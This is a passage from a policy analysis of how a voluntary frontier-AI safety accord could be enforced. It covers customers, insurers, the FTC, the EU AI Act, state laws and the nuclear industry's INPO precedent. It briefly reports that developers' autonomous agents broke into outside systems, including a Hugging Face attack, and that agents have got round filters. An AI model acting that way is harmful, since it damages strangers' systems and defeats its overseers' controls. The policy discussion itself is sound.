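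### Who can make a broken promise expensive?

Customers have the most direct influence. A bank can refuse to renew its contract until it sees the auditor's report. Many business software suppliers already pay for outside security audits that no law requires, because large buyers ask for the results. But customers press hardest on what affects them. The bank cares much more about whether a model leaks the bank's source code than about whether the developer's unreleased agents break into a stranger's website.

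Insurers could charge careful developers less, but the savings may be too small to matter. If a developer pays $30 million a year for cover and its insurer takes 10 per cent off for a clean audit, it saves $3 million, which is trivial for a company with revenue in the tens of billions. Refusing cover would affect a start-up more than a developer that can pay large claims itself. Insurers also have few past claims on which to base a fair price.

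A government can use its purchasing to reward restraint by buying only from developers that keep the Accord. It can also punish restraint, as the Pentagon did when it excluded Anthropic for keeping two restrictions. Export controls are a heavier threat, and the June controls on Anthropic's models probably made later official requests harder to refuse. But officials imposed them without a published test, so a developer can't count on the Accord to protect it from the same treatment, which makes the threat a weaker incentive to keep the Accord.

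Bad publicity matters more when a company wants to sell shares. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic's stock market prospectus warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. A company that lists its shares must describe its risks accurately. If it told investors that an outside auditor checks its models when none did, shareholders could sue. People outside the company can sue over harm caused by its models, and OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. The plaintiffs argue that the models' autonomy is no defence.

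Consumer law can apply to a broken promise even if no accident has occurred. The US Federal Trade Commission may act against companies that deceive consumers, and for years it has done so against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Facebook settled such a case in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the settlement. A developer that advertised yearly safety audits and skipped one could likewise face a charge of deception.

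The charge would be hard to prove if the company had promised only "robust" controls. The dates agreed in December are the most useful addition to the Accord so far, because anyone with access to the records can tell whether a company had hired an auditor by 31 December. It is less clear whether the FTC would act. Duball notes that Trump left it out when he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with bad actors. State attorneys general could bring similar cases under their own laws.

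### Rules with fines behind them

The European Union has the strongest penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but a developer that declines must still meet the AI Act's duties in some other way.

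California's SB 53 has much smaller fines, of up to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion earns that in about 13 minutes. New York's RAISE Act will allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations once it applies in 2027. Under SB 53, a developer can also be liable for breaking its own published safety policy. This gives a voluntary promise legal force, but it also rewards vague drafting. A developer that writes "we will pause" takes on a legal risk that its rival avoids by writing "we may consider pausing". Stelling and colleagues found vague phrases like the second in most of the policies.

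Audits are the next step for the states. Illinois has an audit law, so outside checks there no longer depend only on the Accord. Two California bills from 2025 addressed oversight of the auditors themselves. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would have received some protection in lawsuits, which would have given them a reason to accept inspection. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of conduct, making it harder for companies to hire a lenient one. The two measures would work better together, since developers could otherwise more easily gain legal protection by passing a weak audit.

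State laws of this kind may not last. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones, as Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"* explains.

Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act would put federal oversight under civilian control. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which a House member introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. But Duball described Congress as at an impasse in September. House Speaker Mike Johnson said advances in the technology had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

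### What the nuclear industry did

American nuclear power is a useful precedent for an industry that inspects itself. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran the country's reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

About every two years, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each US nuclear plant, including experienced staff from other companies' plants. The team watches the operators at work, looks for weaknesses and grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps its reports confidential so staff can speak more freely. But chief executives learn one another's grades at a yearly meeting, so the head of the worst plant has to face people whose own businesses could suffer if his plant had an accident. The companies also insure their plants through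 a mutual insurer, which requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up INPO's peer pressure. It licenses reactors, keeps its own inspectors at the plants and can shut a plant down. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then gave the owner's board a scathing account of the management, and the company's two top executives left. Peer pressure helped to change the company, but only after the regulator had stopped the plant from earning money.

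Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades. The commission also tightened its own rules after 1979, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to INPO.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few companies to inspect | Yes | Yes |
| One company's accident hurts the others | Yes, after Three Mile Island | Partly; the 2026 intrusions led to demands for controls on the whole industry |
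| Members don't compete for customers | Mostly true in 1979, when utilities had local monopolies | No |
| Everyone has to take part | Yes, in practice, through the insurer | No |
| Experts agree on what good operation looks like | Largely | Only in part, and models change every few months |
| A regulator can stop the work | Yes | In the EU, for models on its market; no US body licenses frontier models |

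Competition is the hardest difference to overcome. In 1979 a utility that told another how its pump had failed lost no customers. If OpenAI's engineers inspected Anthropic, they would learn about its training methods and launch dates. That would hurt Anthropic and create a risk under competition law, so independent evaluators would have to replace the visiting peers.

The insurance arrangement is easier to copy. Suppose the six signatories each put $500 million into a common fund that compensates anyone whose systems their models break into. A $600 million claim against one company would cost each of the six $100 million. Every member would have a reason to worry about the others' controls, and the fund could charge more to a company that did badly in its inspection. Members that expect few incidents might object to paying for careless members, so the extra charges would have to be large.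 Without a regulator, a careless company could leave the fund just before its charges went up.

### How far to rely on voluntary rules

Speed is the best argument for voluntary rules. The companies signed the Accord 17 days after Amodei called for a slowdown, and its first deadlines fall about three months after the signing. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models more than five years later. Johnson's remark about the obsolete House report also supports this argument, since detailed statutes can become outdated before they take effect.

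Voluntary rules can also draw on the expertise of developers' staff, who have seen how agents get round a filter and can change a control the same week. Staff may also tell an auditor about a near miss that they would hide from a prosecutor. Outside access can produce results without a law, too. Less than two months after Anthropic promised to admit permanent outside evaluators, METR published an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at the company. That is a different subject from whether the company's controls work, but it shows that a developer can give an evaluator access fairly quickly if it wants to.

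The argument against voluntary rules is that a developer may stop wanting to keep them. A company that falls behind has the strongest reason to cut corners, and under the Accord it can replace an auditor who objects. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he was sceptical of "so much faith in self-policing", given that hacking incidents will do more harm as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability and regulation, because the public bears the consequences of developers' decisions. The scores for the 2023 and 2024 promises support the critics, at least on the narrower point that companies carry out the parts that suit them and leave others undone.

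The arguments for speed and expertise apply mainly to the technical controls, which have to change with the models. They are much weaker as reasons to let a company choose its own auditor or decide whether to have one. Congress could require a yearly audit, have an independent body assign the auditor, and make the company publish the main conclusions, while letting engineers choose the alarms and filters. The Accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start". A signatory that means to keep its promises would lose little from such a law, and would no longer have to worry about a rival that doesn't mean to keep its own.
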